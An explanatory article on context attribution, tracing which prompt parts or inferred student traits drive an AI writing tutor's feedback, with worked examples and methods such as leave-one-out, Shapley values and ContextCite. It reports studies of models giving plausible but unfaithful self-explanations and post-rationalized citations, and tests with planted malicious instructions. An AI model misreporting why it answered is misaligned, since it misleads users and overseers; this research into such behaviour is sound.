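# Tracing a language model's response to parts of its prompt or to what it has inferred about the user

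## What it means for an input or an inferred trait to drive a response

Tracing a language model's response means finding out which parts of the model's input, or which traits it inferred about the user from that input, caused it to respond as it did. The question matters in schools. In *Marked Pedagogies*, a study of automated writing feedback, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) note that school districts across the United States are piloting language-model tools that comment on student essays. These comments depend on the essay, but they can also depend on an instruction the student never sees or on a line in a stored profile.

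### From prompt to response

The model's input is the prompt, and in a tutoring system the student types only a small part of it. Software adds standing instructions from the course author, passages retrieved from the course material, a profile or memory of the learner, and the earlier turns of the conversation. *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (Groher, Heissenberger and Vierhauser, 2026) describes a Python tutor of this sort. The tutor's Prompt Manager adds the task description and the code on the student's screen to the student's question if those options are on, and attaches an identifier that links the request to earlier turns. The request then goes to a hosted OpenAI model with a fixed system prompt and a searchable store of lecture slides, code examples and assignment texts.

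In the support tool of *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* (2026), retrieval software converts the question into a representation of its meaning, finds the course passages that match it most closely and inserts them into the prompt. Learner profiles can be elaborate. The tutor in *IntelliCode* (David and Ghosh, 2025) keeps a lasting record of each learner's mastery estimates, misconceptions, review schedule and engagement. The tutor in *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) receives the dialogue history as well as instructions that include a persona, a student profile and learning objectives.

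Tracing a response requires this assembled prompt, not just the chat the student saw. Groher and colleagues log prompts, thread identifiers and context settings, but their list does not mention the retrieved passages, which are needed to rebuild the exact input.

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it and repeats the step. The probability of a response R with tokens r₁, …, rₙ after a prompt P is therefore a product:

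p(R | P) = p(r₁ | P) × p(r₂ | P, r₁) × … × p(rₙ | P, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

Such products become tiny, so researchers use the logarithm, called the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scores parts of a prompt by removing them. To score one sentence in the middle of a response, it includes only that sentence's tokens in the sum, each conditioned on the prompt and the response up to that point.

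A language model processes the prompt through a stack of layers to produce its output probabilities. At each layer, it computes a vector for every token, called the hidden state. The hidden state of a token late in an essay carries information from the preceding text, which can include traits of the writer that the essay never mentions.

### A tutor that comments on spelling

Consider a writing tutor for eighth-graders whose prompt has six parts:

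- (A) the author's instruction to give one comment that will help the learner revise
- (B) a rubric with lines for argument, evidence, and spelling and grammar
- (C) a lesson on evidence
- (D) a profile line with the learner's designation as an English language learner
- (E) the earlier turns of the conversation
- (F) the essay

The tutor's response begins "Look at your spelling", goes through four misspelled words and does not address the argument, which has no supporting evidence. The learner asks why, and so does the author, whose rubric puts argument first.

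Tan and colleagues tested a similar case. They had four older models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama 3 models) write feedback on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders, once with a plain teacher prompt and once with an added sentence about the student. When that sentence identified the student as an English language learner, words such as "spelling", "vocabulary" and "tense" became more frequent, and "evidence", "argument" and "reasoning" became rarer. The twenty words most typical of the labeled feedback rose by 78 percent, from 4.9 percent of the counted words to about 8.7 percent. Some increase was certain because Tan and colleagues had picked those words to separate the two sets of feedback. The direction of the shift is more informative, since the essays were identical.

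### The counterfactual definition

A part of the prompt, such as the rubric or the profile line, drove the response if the response would have differed had that part been different, and the same is true of an inferred trait. This definition follows an old idea in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) summarizes it as reading "c caused e" to mean that without c, e would not have occurred. With a language model, one can test such a claim by changing the prompt and running the model again, and the change in log-probability measures the size of the effect. If deleting line D lowers the probability of "spelling" after "Look at your" from 0.60 to 0.30, the log-probability falls by ln 2, or about 0.69.

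The definition runs into trouble with preemption, where a second cause would produce the same effect if the actual one were absent. David Lewis, whose 1973 version is the best known, later revised it radically because of this problem, according to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Prompts contain many such backup causes. For example, the rubric's line on spelling and the profile line might each be enough to produce the spelling comment, in which case deleting either one alone would not remove the comment.

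Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, therefore distinguish two tests. They call a passage necessary if the model's answer becomes wrong without it, and sufficient if the model still answers correctly when given only a small selection of passages that includes it. They also point out that the model's weights can supply the same information as a passage, and deleting text from the prompt doesn't remove it. Lesson C may score near zero because the model learned the same rules about evidence in training, in which case the low score doesn't mean that the lesson is irrelevant.

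### Target, contrast and replacement

"Why did the tutor write that?" has no single answer until someone chooses a target, the part or feature of the response to explain. The target might be the whole response, its first sentence, or the choice to comment on spelling, however the comment is worded. An input can affect one target and not another. Deleting an earlier turn, for example, may change the comment's wording but not its topic. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) develops counterfactuals over meaningful features, such as the comment's topic, instead of single tokens. The method requires someone to define the features and sample the model several times.

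The answer also depends on the alternative in mind. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, gave GPT-2 the text "Can you stop the dog from" and asked why it continued with "barking". Ordinary methods usually gave most of the credit to the word just before the prediction, which explains the "-ing" and little else. Asked why "barking" and not "crying", their method pointed to "dog"; with "walking" as the alternative it pointed to "stop". For a target t, an alternative f, a prompt x and the same prompt without part i, written x₋ᵢ, the contrastive score in log-probabilities is:

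S = [log p(t | x) − log p(t | x₋ᵢ)] − [log p(f | x) − log p(f | x₋ᵢ)]

Invented numbers for the tutor show how much this matters. Let the full prompt give "spelling" a probability of 0.60 and "argument" 0.10.

| Prompt | p("spelling") | p("argument") | Plain score | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.60 | 0.10 | | |
| Without instruction A | 0.06 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Without profile line D | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 2.08 |

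The author's instruction has the highest plain score, because without it the model would be very unlikely to produce a comment of this kind. But the instruction favors spelling and argument equally. The profile line explains why the comment was about spelling rather than argument, which is what the learner and the author want to know. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) applies the same subtraction to the model's raw scores for the two tokens.

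The effect measured by removing part of a prompt depends on what replaces it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the text and mention a placeholder as another option. In Tan and colleagues' data, telling the models that a student does not meet academic standards raised the share of words typical of that label by 2.4 percentage points compared with a prompt with no label, and by 6.6 points compared with a prompt saying that the student *exceeds* the standards. An opposite label can also have its own effect: "The student is White" slightly raised the share of words typical of feedback to Black students. Deleting line D and replacing it with "native speaker of English" are therefore two different experiments, and a report of either has to state what, if anything, replaced the line.

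### A passage that supports and a passage that caused

Suppose the tutor had written that a claim needs evidence, and had cited lesson C. Anyone can check that the lesson supports the statement, but that doesn't show that the lesson led the model to write it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls sources that support a text "corroborative" and training sources that helped to produce it "contributive". Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the same distinction to prompts. A source corroborates a statement no matter which model wrote it. A passage can also cause a statement without supporting it, as when a model misreads the passage and writes something false as a result.

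Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the model had the document in its context, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. A model asked for the capital of Germany may take "Berlin" from its weights and then cite a document that happens to agree. This citation looks the same as one to a document the model used. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization and found it in up to 57 percent of citations.

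A later test shows that a model can cite a passage that did not produce its answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a 7-billion-parameter model who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt. Across three Wikipedia-based question sets, between 9 and 15 percent of citations moved in this way, compared with 3 percent on a web-based set.

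Khan and Bhuyan compared each result with an unedited control. In one variant, they planted the words in a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence, and 79 to 90 percent of the answers cited that passage. Without any planting, 100 percent did, so the planted words had not raised the citation rate. Wallat and colleagues had no such control and used a different model, so their 57 percent can't be compared directly with Khan and Bhuyan's figures. The planting test shows that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but it doesn't show where the model got "Heath Ledger".

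### Stated and inferred attributes

Line D states an attribute of the user, but the model might have inferred the same attribute from missing articles or unusual verb forms in the essay. Stated and inferred attributes need different tests, because an inferred attribute has no line to delete, and deleting D leaves the evidence in the essay.

Tan and colleagues offer some evidence that explicit labels affect responses more than inferred traits do. When they replaced the labels with names such as Lakisha or Juan, the shifts in feedback were smaller and less consistent. The effects of explicit labels were often ten times as large as those of the students' real characteristics. For those four models, a stated label would be the most likely cause of a shift, but not the only possible one, since some of the small effects were statistically significant.

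Experiments must be designed carefully to keep the two apart. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) criticizes earlier work for using synthetic conversations that conveyed demographic information mostly through stereotypes. It separately controls whether a conversation mentions the user's demographic facts and whether it has stereotypical content. The study also uses probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the user from hidden states. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the response depended on it. Wallat and colleagues repeat an older warning that a model does not necessarily use the information it contains.

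### Faithful and plausible explanations

If asked why it began with spelling, the tutor might reply that correct spelling helps readers follow an argument. This explanation is plausible because a teacher could well give it. It is faithful only if it matches what actually produced the response, so it is unfaithful if line D was the deciding factor. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argued that language models' explanations of themselves are plausible by default, and that most evaluations had rewarded plausibility. The paper warns that a doctor who accepts such an explanation unchecked may give the wrong treatment.

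Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers rely on proxies that make different assumptions and whose results can vary between tasks and models. The word also causes confusion because it has two meanings. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes output that is true to the user's input from reasoning that is true to the model's internal process. For example, a model can summarize an essay faithfully but give a false account of how it chose what to include.

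### One response and a tendency over many

The 2008 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causation distinguishes claims that one event caused another from claims about types of events. Tan and colleagues' finding that the label shifts the feedback over many essays is a claim about types of events, whereas the learner is asking about one comment on one essay.

How often a line changes the response across many runs limits how likely it is to have made the difference in a single one. Suppose the tutor opens with spelling in sixty of a hundred runs on this essay with line D, and in thirty of a hundred without it. If each run with the line is paired with a run that lacks it but uses the same random draws, at most thirty of the sixty spelling responses can be paired with another spelling response. The line therefore made the difference in at least half of the sixty, but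 we can't tell from the counts alone whether this learner's response was one of them.

### What each question requires

With text-only access, a tester sends prompts and reads responses, and has to estimate probabilities by repeated sampling. Token probabilities save much of that work, but the kind matters. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived guide, describes an interface that returns log-probabilities for the tokens the model has just generated and for a few alternatives. Re-scoring a fixed sentence under a changed prompt requires the log-probability of text that the tester supplies. vLLM, an open-source program for running models on one's own hardware, can return this, according to a forum answer titled *What is the purpose of prompt logprobs?*

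Hosted models offer less access, if developers' forum posts are right. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message that rules out log-probabilities for reasoning models, though *GPT-5.1/5.2* reports getting them from those models with reasoning switched off. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, while the older 2.5 Flash still did. Reading hidden states normally requires a copy of the model's weights.

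| Question about the tutor | Method | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the lesson support the statement that cites it? | Compare the two texts | Text only |
| Which prompt part made this sentence more likely? | Remove each part and re-score the sentence | Token probabilities for supplied text |
| Why spelling rather than argument? | Remove each part and compare the effect on both continuations | Token probabilities for supplied text |
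| Does the profile line change feedback in general? | Run many essays through pairs of prompts that differ only in that line | Text only |
| Did the model infer that the learner is still learning English? | Train a probe | Hidden states |
| Did that inference change the response? | Steering: add a vector to the hidden states during generation | Hidden states, with the ability to change them |
| Is the tutor's own explanation faithful? | Change the factor it names and see whether the response changes | Text only |

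## Scoring parts of a prompt by removing them

The most direct way to find which part of a prompt made a sentence more likely is to remove parts and measure how the sentence's probability changes. Researchers had long explained the output of classifiers this way, and in 2024 Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced the name "context attribution" for the same task with a language model's prompt. The tester fixes the response, divides the prompt into parts, chooses what replaces a removed part, recalculates the response's probability with parts removed, and uses the changes to score each part.

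### Preparing the test

The tester saves the response the learner received and measures the probability of that same text in every later run, because a newly generated response would differ partly by chance. When scoring a single sentence, the model still reads the response up to that point, and that earlier text can hide the effect of a prompt part. For example, after "Look at your spelling", a list of misspelled words is likely whatever the profile contains. To explain why the tutor chose spelling, the tester should score the opening words instead of the list.

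Next, the tester decides which parts of the prompt to score and which to always keep. Cohen-Wang and colleagues score the articles or documents in the prompt and always keep the user's question. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) also keeps the instruction in place. The same arithmetic works for an author's instruction or a rubric line, but these two papers report accuracy only for documents. In the tutor's prompt, the essay (F) should usually stay too. Without it the model has nothing to comment on, and a high score for F would only confirm that the comment was about the essay.

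Parts can be tokens, sentences or whole passages, but sentences are the usual choice. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) argues that a sentence is the smallest unit that states a complete thought, while a single word is ambiguous. A learner or author can also read a sentence and judge whether its score makes sense.

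Passages need fewer runs and keep together sentences that refer to each other, so they suit long prompts. Wang and colleagues cut documents into 100-word passages. But the author can't tell from a high score for a whole lesson which line to edit. Tokens are useful when the target is a number or a name, or when one sentence contains several facts. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drug recommendation that mentions both a benefit and a risk, each with its own evidence. However, deleting single tokens often leaves broken text.

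In one of their datasets, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept a document's title as long as at least one of its sentences remained. Testers can treat a rubric's headings the same way, whatever unit they remove.

The tester must also choose what replaces a removed part. Deletion is easy, but it can leave an odd prompt, such as the label "Student profile:" with nothing after it. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid the gap by averaging over everything that could have stood there. For the token at position i, their probabilistic attribution score is:

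Aᵢ = log p(R | P) − log Σₜ q(t) × p(R | P with t at position i)

The sum runs over all tokens t in the vocabulary, and q(t) is the probability of t at that position given the rest of the prompt. A language model predicts each token only from the text before it, so Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule to compute q(t) from the model's probability for t given the earlier text and its probability for the later text once t is in place.

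A negative score means that other tokens would, on average, have made the response more likely. For example, a small Llama model gave a muddled answer to a prompt, labeled "Passage", about the launch date of the Cassini space probe. Part of that label had a negative score, and changing the label to "Sentence" made the answer coherent.

The calculation takes a lot of computation because it requires the response's probability with each token in the vocabulary placed at each position. Shilpika and colleagues tested it on only seven prompts and on eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. For the profile line (D), a tester could apply the same idea with little computation by averaging over the few designations that a profile can contain.

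The software re-scores the saved response by appending it to the altered prompt and running the model once over both. This gives the response's log-probability without generating new text. Shilpika and colleagues warn that log-probabilities can vary slightly between identical runs, because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order. The tester can re-score the response with the unaltered prompt several times to see how large a difference must be to exceed this variation.

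### Leave-one-out and redundant parts

The simplest score is leave-one-out, the drop in log-probability when one part is missing:

LOOᵢ = log p(R | P) − log p(R | P₋ᵢ)

Here P₋ᵢ is the prompt without part i. A prompt with n parts needs n + 1 passes, one for the full prompt and one for each removal. Wang and colleagues subtract probabilities rather than log-probabilities, so a drop from 0.80 to 0.78 counts the same as a drop from 0.04 to 0.02. In log-probabilities, the first drop is 0.025 and the second is 0.69.

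Leave-one-out fails when two parts can replace each other. Suppose the lesson (C) ends with a reminder to check spelling, and this reminder and the profile line (D) are each enough to produce "Look at your spelling". The author's instruction, the rubric, the conversation and the essay stay in the prompt throughout.

| Parts present | Probability of the comment | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| C and D | 0.80 | −0.22 |
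| Only C | 0.78 | −0.25 |
| Only D | 0.78 | −0.25 |
| Neither | 0.10 | −2.30 |

Removing C lowers the comment's log-probability by ln(0.80/0.78), or about 0.025, and removing D does the same. Removing both lowers it by ln(0.80/0.10), or 2.08. Together the two parts make the comment eight times as likely, but an author who saw only the leave-one-out scores would conclude that neither mattered. A part can also score low because it repeats information the model already had.

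Redundancy can cause leave-one-out to miss the passages responsible for an answer. Wang and colleagues planted the same false instruction at five random places in long documents and then searched for the passages that contained it. Only 17 to 21 percent of the passages that leave-one-out picked were planted ones, because whenever one copy was removed, the model still gave the false answer based on the others.

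Single text contribution instead runs the model with one part at a time. In the example, C and D each get a probability of 0.78, so the method identifies both. It fails when a response needs two parts together. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that says Alice is taller than Bob and, elsewhere, that Bob is taller than Charlie. The model can conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie only by combining the two sentences. Leave-one-out identifies both sentences, because removing either one removes the support for the conclusion.

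### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members, covers both cases. To compute it, one starts from a prompt without the parts in question, adds them back one at a time, and credits each part with the increase it brings. This credit depends on the order in which the parts are added, so a part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

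Two parts can be added in two orders. If C is added first, it raises the log-probability by ln(0.78/0.10) = 2.054. If C is added second, D has already raised the probability to 0.78, so C adds only ln(0.80/0.78) = 0.025. The average is 1.04. D gets the same score, and the two scores add up to 2.08, which is how much the log-probability drops when both parts are removed.

For n parts, let v(S) be the log-probability of the response when the prompt contains only the parts in the set S. The Shapley value of part i is:

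φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't include i. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. In any order, the increases add up to the difference between the full prompt and the prompt with none of the parts, so the Shapley values also add up to that difference.

An author who wants to get rid of the spelling comment may need different edits even when the Shapley values are the same. In the original example, C and D get 1.04 each, and deleting only one of them does almost nothing. They would also get 1.04 each if either one alone left the probability at 0.10 and only the two together raised it to 0.80, but then deleting either one would be enough. They would get 1.04 again if each alone raised the probability to 0.28, and deleting one would then lower it from 0.80 to 0.28. A report of Shapley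 values should therefore also give the effect of removing each part alone and of removing the pair.

The exact calculation needs the response's probability for every subset of the parts. With n parts, that takes 2ⁿ passes, or 64 for six parts and more than a million for twenty. For longer prompts, testers average over randomly drawn orders of the parts instead, which takes about n passes per order. Wang and colleagues point out that when the prompt is long, a few orders give poor estimates and many orders take too long.

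### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite to need far fewer passes. The method replaces the language model with a simple formula that predicts how the response's probability changes as parts come and go, and reads the scores off the formula:

1. Choose a random subset of the parts, keeping each with a probability of one half.
2. Run the model on the prompt with only those parts and record the probability p of the fixed response.
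3. Convert p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which makes them awkward to fit with a linear formula, whereas log-odds can take any value.
4. Repeat this for 32 to 256 random subsets.
5. Fit the linear formula b + w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ to the log-odds, where vᵢ is 1 if part i was present and 0 if it was missing.
6. Use the weight wᵢ as the score of part i.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the weights and so sets most of them to zero. This reflects the finding that only a few sentences matter for most statements. In one example, the prompt contained 98 sentences about Antarctica and the method used 32 random subsets. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, but LASSO can give a good answer if nearly all the weights are zero, and here just two sentences were mainly responsible. For a long response,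 p is so small that the log-odds and log-probability are practically equal.

The linear formula assumes that the effects of the parts add up. They nearly did in the Antarctica example, but the effects of redundant parts don't. Fitting the formula to the four probabilities for C and D, without the LASSO penalty, gives each part a weight of 1.79, so both get credit, unlike with leave-one-out. But the formula then predicts a probability of 0.61 with one part present and 0.90 with both, when the true values are 0.78 and 0.80. It therefore wrongly predicts a clear drop when one of the two parts is removed.

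Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about a Wikipedia article, questions that require several documents, and summaries of news articles. They removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the target sentence fell. They also measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects. Overall, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out with only 32 random subsets. Leave-one-out is by definition the best possible method for choosing a single sentence to remove.

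When a malicious sentence planted in a document had changed the model's response, ContextCite also gave that sentence the highest score more than 95 percent of the time, although two of the test sets had only 20 and 22 prompts. In one miss, Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about the town of Tupper Lake that contained a planted string designed to cause a refusal. ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a war protester who had set himself on fire. The model refused even without the planted string, so the score had identified a cause that the researchers did not expect.

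### Cheaper scores and longer prompts

Later methods mainly reduce the amount of computation. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) speeds up leave-one-out in three ways, the first of which is to reuse earlier results. A transformer's computations for a token don't depend on later tokens, so the software can keep its results for everything before the removed part. This should halve the work, but in practice it made leave-one-out about 1.6 times faster.

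Second, AttriBoT scores whole paragraphs, then scores individual sentences only in the highest-scoring paragraphs. On a set of questions that require several Wikipedia articles to answer, the correlation between a paragraph's score and the sum of its sentences' scores was 0.97.

Third, a smaller model from the same family can re-score the large model's response. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model that wrote the responses. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.88. The combined method can be more than 300 times as fast as exact leave-one-out.

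Liu and colleagues report that AttriBoT matches ContextCite's quality with far less computation, but they measured quality by agreement with exact leave-one-out. The comparison can't show which method handles redundancy better, and AttriBoT has the failure described above. The paragraph shortcut adds another risk because it relies on sentence scores adding up to the paragraph score. For C and D, two scores of 0.025 don't add up to 2.08. If redundant sentences are in different paragraphs, AttriBoT can give both paragraphs low scores and discard them before scoring their sentences.

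TracLLM, the method of Wang and colleagues, instead searches for the K parts that contributed most. It divides the prompt into slightly more than K groups, scores each group as a whole, keeps the K highest-scoring groups, splits each in half and repeats until every group is a single part. With 200 passages and K = 5, the search starts with 8 groups of 25 and never handles more than 10 groups at once. Using Shapley values estimated from ten random orders, it finishes after six rounds and about 600 passes through the model, compared with 2,000 for scoring all 200 passages directly.

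Wang and colleagues add two adjustments. They average only the largest increases, for example the top 20 percent, because a part may matter only when another is already present. They also run several scoring methods and keep the highest score each part receives. Both adjustments help find the responsible parts but make the scores less meaningful as measures of how large each part's effect is. In the redundancy example, the largest increases for C all come from orders in which C comes before D, so C scores about 2.05. D scores the same, and the two scores add up to 4.1, about twice the joint effect of C and D.

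The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B and two kinds of planted text: a false instruction inserted five times into long documents, and five false passages added to the collection from which the system retrieved its material. Precision is the share of a method's chosen passages that had been planted.

| Method | Precision, planted instructions | Time | Precision, planted passages | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
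| Leave-one-out | 0.17–0.21 | 182–464 s | 0.24–0.34 | 19–33 s |
| One part at a time | 0.94–0.98 | 4–5 s | 0.75–0.87 | about 2 s |
| Shapley, 5 or 10 orders | 0.68–0.79 | 418–1,043 s | 0.71–0.82 | 108–152 s |
| ContextCite, 500 subsets | 0.72–0.90 | 362–648 s | 0.74–0.83 | 102–180 s |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 359–645 s | 0.78–0.89 | 96–144 s |

TracLLM has the best precision overall, but running the model with one part at a time does almost as well in about a hundredth of the time. The tests favor this simple method because each planted text was generally enough to produce the false answer by itself. They also put leave-one-out at a disadvantage, because when one planted text was removed, others could still produce the false answer. The results provide little evidence of how well these methods would trace a tutor's response that depends on an instruction, a rubric line and an essay together.

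Xiao and colleagues' TokenShapley scores single tokens without re-running the language model. For each token in the source text, it stores a vector that represents the words before that token. To explain a token in the response, it finds the stored vectors closest to the vector for the question and the response so far, then predicts the next token by a vote among the tokens attached to those stored vectors. This predictor stands in for the language model and is simple enough that TokenShapley can compute exact Shapley values for it. Xiao and colleagues report accuracy gains of 11 to 23 percent over earlier methods on two datasets.

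These Shapley values describe the vote, not the language model. Under the formula, a token in the source text can get a positive score only if it is identical to the response token being explained. The method can therefore trace a date or a name to its source, but it can't trace the word "spelling" in the tutor's response to a profile line that says only "English language learner".

### When the model returns only text

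Without probabilities, the tester has to generate new responses from the altered prompts and compare them with the original response. Wang and colleagues suggest comparing them with the BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and report that their search still works with it. But BLEU treats a reworded comment as a different one, so counting how many of the new responses comment on spelling is a better way to explain the choice of topic. The count helps explain why the model tends to comment on spelling, rather than why it wrote this exact sentence.

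Smaller effects take more responses to detect. At the usual 5 percent significance level, a tester needs about 40 responses from each prompt to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 0.60 to 0.30 in the share of spelling comments. Detecting a fall from 0.80 to 0.78 would take about 6,500 from each, though one re-scoring pass per prompt is enough if the probabilities are available. When both C and D are missing and the share falls to 0.10, ten responses from each prompt are usually enough. With the randomness in generation turned off, each comparison needs only one response per prompt, but the tester sees only whether the text changed and misses any shift too small to change it.

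ContextCite's random subsets also work with text. LIME, an older method of the same kind, fits a linear formula to the results of random removals. Rezaee and colleagues adapted it to measure how much of the target sentence's content remains in each new response. Their version needs 1,000 model calls for a prompt of about 15 sentences.

Their own method calls the model only during training. They use 20,000 calls to collect prompts and responses, then train a small network to assign each pair a number called the energy, which is low for real pairs and high for pairs with mismatched sentences. A second network learns to select prompt sentences so that the selected ones have low energy with the target and the remaining ones have high energy with it. After 20 prompts, the method has used fewer calls in total than LIME.

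To test the selections, Rezaee and colleagues had models write short biographies from lists of facts. They then generated new biographies from only the selected facts and from only the remaining ones, and measured how strongly each implied the target sentence. A better selection should give a larger difference between the two scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 0.11 with their method, 0.13 with LIME and −0.24 with random selection. When they measured the target sentence's log-probability instead, the difference was 0.12 with their method and 0.42 with LIME.

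The trained network is much better than chance but weaker than LIME, which removes sentences and measures how the response changes. The network learns which prompt sentences usually go with which responses, and Rezaee and colleagues describe it as observational, not causal. It is also limited to the type of task it was trained on. A school platform could use it to screen thousands of similar essays, but an answer to one learner's complaint should be based on removing sentences from that learner's prompt.

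### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in the access they need and in how they handle redundant parts. In the table, n is the number of prompt parts.

| Method | Access | Model calls | Unit | Redundant parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Probabilities for supplied text | n + 1 | Any | Both score near zero |
| Exact Shapley values | Probabilities for supplied text | 2ⁿ | Any, if there are few | Share the credit |
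| ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues | Probabilities for supplied text | 32–256 | Mostly sentences | Both get credit, but the formula assumes that effects add up |
| AttriBoT, Liu and colleagues | A copy of the model or a smaller relative | At most about n + 1, mostly cheaper ones | Sentences or paragraphs | Both score near zero |
| TracLLM, Wang and colleagues | Probabilities, or text with BLEU | Grows with the logarithm of n | Passages | Both get credit, often too much |
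| TokenShapley, Xiao and colleagues | Text and a model that supplies vectors | No re-runs with parts removed | Tokens | Share the credit if they match the response token |
| Probabilistic score, Shilpika and colleagues | Probabilities for every possible token | At least one per vocabulary entry and position | Tokens | Both score near zero |
| LIME with new responses | Text | Up to 1,000 | Sentences | Both get credit, but the formula assumes that effects add up |
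| Energy-based network, Rezaee and colleagues | Text | 20,000 for training, then none | Sentences | No fixed rule |

The writing tutor doesn't need the approximations at first. If the conversation and the essay stay in place, the tester has four parts to remove: the instruction, the rubric, the lesson and the profile line. These have 16 subsets, so 16 passes give the exact Shapley values and the effect of every single and joint removal. With text-only access and 40 responses per subset, the same analysis takes 640 responses. The tester can then split the highest-scoring part into sentences or rubric lines and score those, using ContextCite if there are many.

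Some of the 16 prompts contain neither the instruction nor the rubric, and a model that receives only an essay and a lesson may not write feedback. Shapley values and ContextCite both include such prompts in their averages, so the scores partly reflect prompts that never occur when learners use the system. Keeping the instruction in every prompt avoids most of this problem and reduces the 16 prompts to eight, but then the instruction gets no score.

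## Scoring parts of a prompt from the model's internal computation

A tester with the model's weights can also score parts of a prompt without removing them, using the computation that produced the response. A forward pass computes attention weights and hidden states for every token. A backward pass, which developers normally use for training, computes how sensitive the output is to each number in the input. Both cover all the tokens at once, so the number of runs doesn't grow with the number of parts.

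### Integrated gradients

A language model first turns each token into a vector of numbers, its embedding. The gradient is the rate at which the target's log-probability changes when one of these numbers changes slightly. It can be close to zero even for an important part of the prompt, because the output may no longer respond to small changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the function would be 0 if x were 0. Similarly, if the profile line (D) makes the word "spelling" almost certain, slightly changing the line's embeddings barely affects the word's probability, but removing the line could change it a lot.

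Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral input called the baseline, moves in a straight line to the real input and averages the gradient along the way. For input x, baseline x′ and output F, the score of the i-th number is:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example above, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the function. The tester scores a part of the prompt by adding up the scores of all the numbers in the embeddings of that part's tokens.

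The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over equally spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 percent of F(x) − F(x′), though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking the total and adding points if it is off.

The recommended baseline for text sets every embedding to zero. The scores then explain the difference between the response's probability under the real prompt and its probability under an input the model never receives in use. The tester can also set only some embeddings to zero. If the baseline zeroes only the lesson (C) and the profile line, their two scores add up to the joint effect of zeroing both.

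Completeness determines what the scores add up to, but not how that total is divided among the parts. Suppose a function outputs the smaller of two numbers, and the first rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one along the whole path. Shapley values give each number half the credit, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective. Several proofs show that integrated gradients is the only method that meets a particular set of formal requirements, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the type of method and the path in advance.

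Integrated gradients saves little computation on the tutor's prompt, because 16 forward passes give exact Shapley values for its four parts. It becomes useful when the tester wants a score for each of several thousand tokens.

### Attention weights

Attention is the step in which a model moves information from one token to another. Each layer has several attention heads. For each token, a head computes a weight for that token and every earlier one. The weights add up to 1, and the head uses them to average vectors it computes from those tokens.

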